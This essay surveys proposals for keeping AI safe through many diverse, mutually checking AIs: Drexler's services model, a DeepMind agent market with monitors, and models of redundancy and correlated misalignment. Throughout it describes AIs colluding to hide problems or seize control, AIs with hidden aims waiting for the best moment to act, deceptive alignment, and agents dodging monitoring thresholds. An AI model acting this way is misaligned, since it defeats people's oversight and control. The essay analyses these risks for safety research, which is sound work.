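In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to the common picture of superintelligence as a single mind that pursues goals. Many specialised systems would each perform limited tasks, and together they could do whatever people hope to get from a single superintelligent agent.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* explains how an organisation could run a large project this way. Several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents then carry out the steps within a budget and schedule, while other AIs monitor the work and report to people.

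With many different AIs, nobody has to trust any single one. Suppose a faulty AI proposes a flood barrier with a hidden weakness, and three other AIs each have a 70% chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If they all miss the same weaknesses, the chance is still 70%.

Drexler concludes that people can use very capable AI safely before they know how to align it reliably. Alignment alone would not be enough, because people can use a well-behaved AI for harmful purposes. Drexler still considers progress in alignment extremely important, because it makes AI more useful, including for safety.

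### Would the AIs cooperate against people?

The arrangement fails if the AIs that should find problems help to hide them, as sceptics expect superhuman AIs to do. Suppose 20 AIs could seize control together and then draw lots for everything. If none of them gets anything it wants while people are in charge, each would prefer a one in 20 chance to no chance, even if their goals aren't similar. The deal loses its appeal only in special cases, such as when two AIs have exactly opposite goals, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

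Sceptics add that such AIs might predict each other's decisions well enough to rely on each other, while people could not predict the AIs at all. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that it is unnatural to expect AIs to cooperate with people but not with each other.

Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, and that designers can control these.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
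| --- | --- |
| Only a few AIs need to take part | Many AIs need to take part |
| It works even if some AIs refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They make repeated decisions and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
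| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are practical and often useful for other reasons. An organisation that wants good answers will ask several models anyway and have others look for mistakes. If a model does not change or remember anything from one problem to the next, each answer is in effect a single decision.

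Using many AIs gives much less protection if they are alike. Suppose each of 20 AIs has a 10% chance of exposing a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 run on one model and always make the same decision, that chance is 90%. Blocking messages between them would not change this, because identical AIs can reach the same decision without communicating.

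If any AI caught deceiving people were shut down, each AI would have a reason to confess before another did. That reason is weak if every AI is confident that the others will stay silent. Nobody can yet test how superhuman AIs would behave in this position, so neither side can prove its case.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to maintain Drexler's conditions, since it began when supposedly isolated agents found a shared channel. But it is not a fair test of Drexler's design, because most of the agents ran on the same model and OpenAI had not given any of them the job of exposing the others. Drexler's argument is strongest for AIs that answer questions inside a carefully designed structure, and weaker for agents that thousands of companies release independently, because nobody decides which of those agents can communicate.

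### A market for agents with four layers of protection

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this less orderly situation in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has this ability alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent searches for news, another extracts figures from company documents, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. Developers might not recognise such a "patchwork AGI", because tests of the individual agents would not reveal it.

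Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection. One layer is the market's own rules, under which agents could reach the internet, banks and other outside systems only through monitored gateways. Each agent would also have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity surged.

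Agents would also pay for problems they cause for others. For example, an agent that adds a 95% redundant entry to a shared database would pay a high fee, because the entry makes the database harder for everyone to search.

A separate layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop the agent. In another, people and software would watch for groups of agents whose joint abilities suddenly increase. Some thresholds for intervention would be secret, so that agents could not stay just below them. The final layer is external regulation, including legal liability, insurance and measures to stop any group of agents from accumulating too much power or computing capacity.

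Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a stake, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose cheating earns $1,000 if it succeeds, and the overseer catches one attempt in five. Cheating then earns $800 on average before counting lost stakes, so the stake has to exceed $4,000 to make it unprofitable. But a stake can't deter an agent that doesn't realise it is doing harm, such as Claude Mythos 5 when it mistook the real internet for a simulation.

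Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. They also acknowledge that the layers are robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The market also needs some central infrastructure, such as the register of identities, which a powerful company or the agents themselves could capture. Every agent would depend on this infrastructure, much as many programs depend on the same few npm packages.

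The market would not automatically contain many designs. Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents may be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies share the model's errors. Limits on the power of any one group would not prevent a thousand small companies from choosing the same model. Tomašev and colleagues recommend research into rules that would maintain diversity, but do not work out the rules in detail.

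### Will advanced AIs be aligned or misaligned together?

There are economic reasons to expect little variety in alignment. Training the most advanced model costs far more than running another copy of it, so most organisations will buy access instead of training their own. Those that train a competing model will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use existing models to help build new ones, which may then have similar alignment. Smaller developers might eventually take more risks, but by then their models could be too far behind the best to pose a serious threat.

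If this is right, advanced AIs will all be about equally aligned. Well-aligned AIs could not restrain misaligned ones, because the two kinds would not exist at the same time. People might also get little warning, since AIs with the same hidden aims could all wait for the best moment to act. The alignment of the first advanced AI would therefore be critical.

Critics of this argument accept that AIs will have similar algorithms but doubt that this makes their alignment similar. Companies train the same base model further on different data for different tasks, which could change its aims. Supporters reply that once a model is general enough, further training only shows it which task to do and leaves its aims unchanged. The disagreement is partly about when a model acquires its aims. If it acquires them in the training that all its versions share, any misalignment in one version is likely to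 be present in the others.

Critics also expect more warning, because the first deceptive AIs may be too incompetent to hide what they are doing. Developers could then change their methods. Similarity between AIs also doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate, since people have very similar brains and still fight wars.

The evidence so far is mixed. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, which supports the expectation that AIs will be similar. But even models from one company differ in how well aligned they are. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident with newer Claude models, they did better than Mythos 5 but still often caused severe harm. Models can therefore differ in how often they misbehave and still be vulnerable to the same situation.

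### How many AIs does it take to stop one?

*“Redundant” AI alignment* uses a simple mathematical model to estimate whether AIs could keep each other under control. Each AI has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution, and some probability p of going out of control. The others stop it if their combined capability exceeds its own. Otherwise there is a catastrophe.

The benefit of adding AIs depends on how well they combine their strength. If they cannot cooperate at all, the others are together only as strong as the strongest of them, so they cannot stop the most capable AI. The risk then equals the chance that this AI goes out of control, however many others there are. If more capable AIs are harder to align, adding AIs increases this risk, because the strongest member of a larger group is usually more capable.

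If they cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that n − 1 of them add up to less than x is xⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, which averages 1/n! over all values of x. Any of the n AIs could be the one that outweighs the rest, so the probability of a catastrophe is

p / (n − 1)!

With p = 5%, this is 2.5% for three AIs, 0.2% for five and about one in 7 million for ten.

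Real cooperation would have costs, and an AI that plans to escape can choose its moment. The model therefore gives M cooperating AIs with a total capability of S a strength of

aS / Mᶜ

where c measures how hard it is to cooperate, and a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. Suppose all the AIs have a capability of 1, with c = 0.5 and a = 0.25. M helpers then have a strength of 0.25√M, so it takes at least 17 of them to stop one AI. In a smaller group, any AI that goes out of control succeeds, and each addition only creates another chance for this to happen. The risk rises from 5% with one AI to 40% with ten and 58% with 17. With 18 AIs, it suddenly drops to zero.

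The drop to zero is misleading because the model counts every other AI as a helper, even one that has also gone out of control. If such AIs do not help, a group of 18 fails when two or more are out of control at once, and the risk of that is about 23%. A group of 20 fails only when four or more are, which lowers the risk to 1.6%. A few spare AIs therefore make a large difference, as long as their faults are independent. If there is a 5% chance that a shared fault affects all of them, the risk can't fall below 5%, however large the group is.

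Nobody knows the true values of p, c and a, so *“Redundant” AI alignment* reports results for a range of plausible values, with p averaging 5%. In the first scenario, the AIs differ moderately in capability, and one that is a standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median AI. The risk with ten AIs is then at most 15% in 95% of cases, and with 200 AIs it is very likely 1% or less. In the second scenario, capabilities have diverged widely, and the same figure is about 24 times. Risks above 10% then remain quite likely even with 200 AIs. The essay therefore recommends redundancy while superhuman AI is new, but predicts that it will become less effective as some AIs become much more capable than others.

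### When alignment is correlated

The model treats faults as independent, and its main omission is the possibility that several AIs defect together. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* includes shared faults. With probability p, the AIs' common training produces faulty AIs. Each AI then has probability ε of turning out differently from the rest. In a large population, the share of faulty AIs is about 1 − ε if the common training went wrong and about ε if it did not.

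Suppose the chance of a catastrophe equals the share of faulty AIs raised to the power η. The overall risk is then

p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η

The table gives this risk for p = 5%.

| How danger grows with the share of faulty AIs | Identical AIs (ε = 0) | Some variation (ε = 10%) | More variation (ε = 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few are already very dangerous (η = 0.5) | 5% | 35% | 56% |
| In proportion (η = 1) | 5% | 14% | 32% |
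| Faster than in proportion (η = 2) | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Slight until most are faulty (η = 4) | 5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

When a few faulty AIs are enough to cause a catastrophe, variation is harmful. When danger grows more than proportionally with the number of faulty AIs, some variation helps, but too much can still be harmful. For η = 2, the best value of ε is 5%, which only reduces the risk from 5% to 4.75%.

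This model is unfavourable to diversity in one respect, because it assumes that variation is as likely to make a sound AI faulty as it is to make a faulty AI sound. Since the common training usually succeeds, most AIs are sound to begin with, and a variation of 10% raises the average share of faulty AIs from 5% to 14%. In the earlier example of ten systems, diversity left the average number of failures unchanged. Developers who choose among several well-tested designs may come close to that example, while those who add poorly tested designs just for variety are closer to this model.

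### Harm without a faulty AI

AIs can also cause harm together when none of them has a design error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they share a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete. Aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests clash. Errors that are acceptable in one agent can also accumulate in a network.

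Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI systems that reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. To secure a table for their users, they make bookings they don't need, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Suppose there are 100 tables and 100 groups of diners, and each assistant tries to book two tables and cancels one too late for anyone else to use. The first 50 groups book every table, so half the tables stand empty and half the groups get no table. Each assistant did what its user wanted. Replacing some of the assistants with a different model would not help if booking twice still benefited their users, but a fee for late cancellation might.

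Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition alone will eliminate bad behaviour. Cooperation tends to develop when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating before the damage builds up. These conditions often don't hold for AI agents, because companies can retrain them or hide who is responsible for them. Trivedi and colleagues also cite research in which pricing agents based on language models set prices above the competitive level on their own.

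A single AI might not avoid such problems. Trivedi and colleagues point out that it would still operate among people, institutions and other programs that change their behaviour in response to it.

### Seven alignment techniques with overlapping weaknesses

Developers can also apply diversity to a single AI by combining several safety techniques, in the hope that one will work where another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions.

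Suppose one technique fails 1% of the time and ten others each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, and the single technique is better. Even a small overlap can remove the advantage of using ten. Under the beta-factor model from nuclear engineering, if a shared cause accounts for one-tenth of each technique's failures, all ten fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than using the single technique.

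Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers train models today. In training with human feedback, people rate the model's answers. In training with AI feedback, another model rates them according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to outperform its supervisor.

The other four are more varied. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

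The table summarises which techniques Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
| --- | --- |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
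| AI pretends to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AIs collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
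| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that suit current training methods are all vulnerable to the same five conditions, so combining them adds little protection against any of them. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition affects both. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no definite weakness, but Dung and Mai caution that it will take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with today's methods.

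These judgements are tentative, and Dung and Mai's detailed discussion is less favourable to two of the techniques than their summary. There they treat very high capability as a definite problem for Scientist AI, and suggest that the AIs used in amplification might deceive people or collude. They also don't estimate how likely each condition is, or how often a vulnerable technique would fail.

The selection of conditions probably exaggerates the overlap. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general weaknesses and left out those specific to one technique, such as the possibility that false claims are as persuasive as true ones in a debate. They also left out methods such as monitoring, which limit the harm a misaligned AI can do and may still work when training has failed.

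A less reliable technique can therefore be the more valuable addition if its failures overlap less with those of the technique already in use. If a developer's current technique fails 1% of the time, adding one that fails 2% of the time, including every time the first does, leaves the risk that both fail at 1%, while adding one that fails 10% of the time but independently reduces it to 0.1%. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping alternative methods in reserve, as seed companies did with normal corn. Because the techniques with the fewest weaknesses tend to be costly, companies in a race may not develop them, so Dung and Mai see a role for public funding.

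### What each side has to assume

Relying on many AIs works only if they would fail for different reasons. People who expect the AIs to be misaligned together think the causes lie in methods and data that all developers share. Developers can test to some extent whether models share a flaw by putting other models in situations where one has misbehaved. But such tests can't reveal a flaw that appears only in situations nobody has thought of.

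The AIs also need comparable power, because no group can restrain a member that is stronger than all the others combined. This can conflict with the need for variety. If developers try very different methods, some will probably produce much more capable AIs than others. Developers could keep the AIs equal by copying the best method, but that would make them alike. Sceptics have to assume that one AI will become far more powerful than the rest or that the strongest ones will work together.

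Sound AIs must also be able to notice a faulty one and stop it in time. They need to see what it is doing, and they need either the power to intervene or someone to alert. Measures that prevent collusion can make this harder. Limiting an AI's information and preventing it from contacting the others makes it less able to collude, but may also leave it unable to recognise a fault in another AI's work.

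Finally, the proposal works only if no single failure can be irreversible. If one AI could cause a permanent catastrophe alone, adding different AIs would create more chances for one, as with the ten laboratories that store a dangerous virus. Supporters of a varied population therefore have to assume that people are able to limit what each AI can do. The seL4 operating system kernel limits software this way, letting each component use only the parts of the machine for which it has explicit permission. Similar limits on AIs would reduce the damage from a design error even if every AI shared it.
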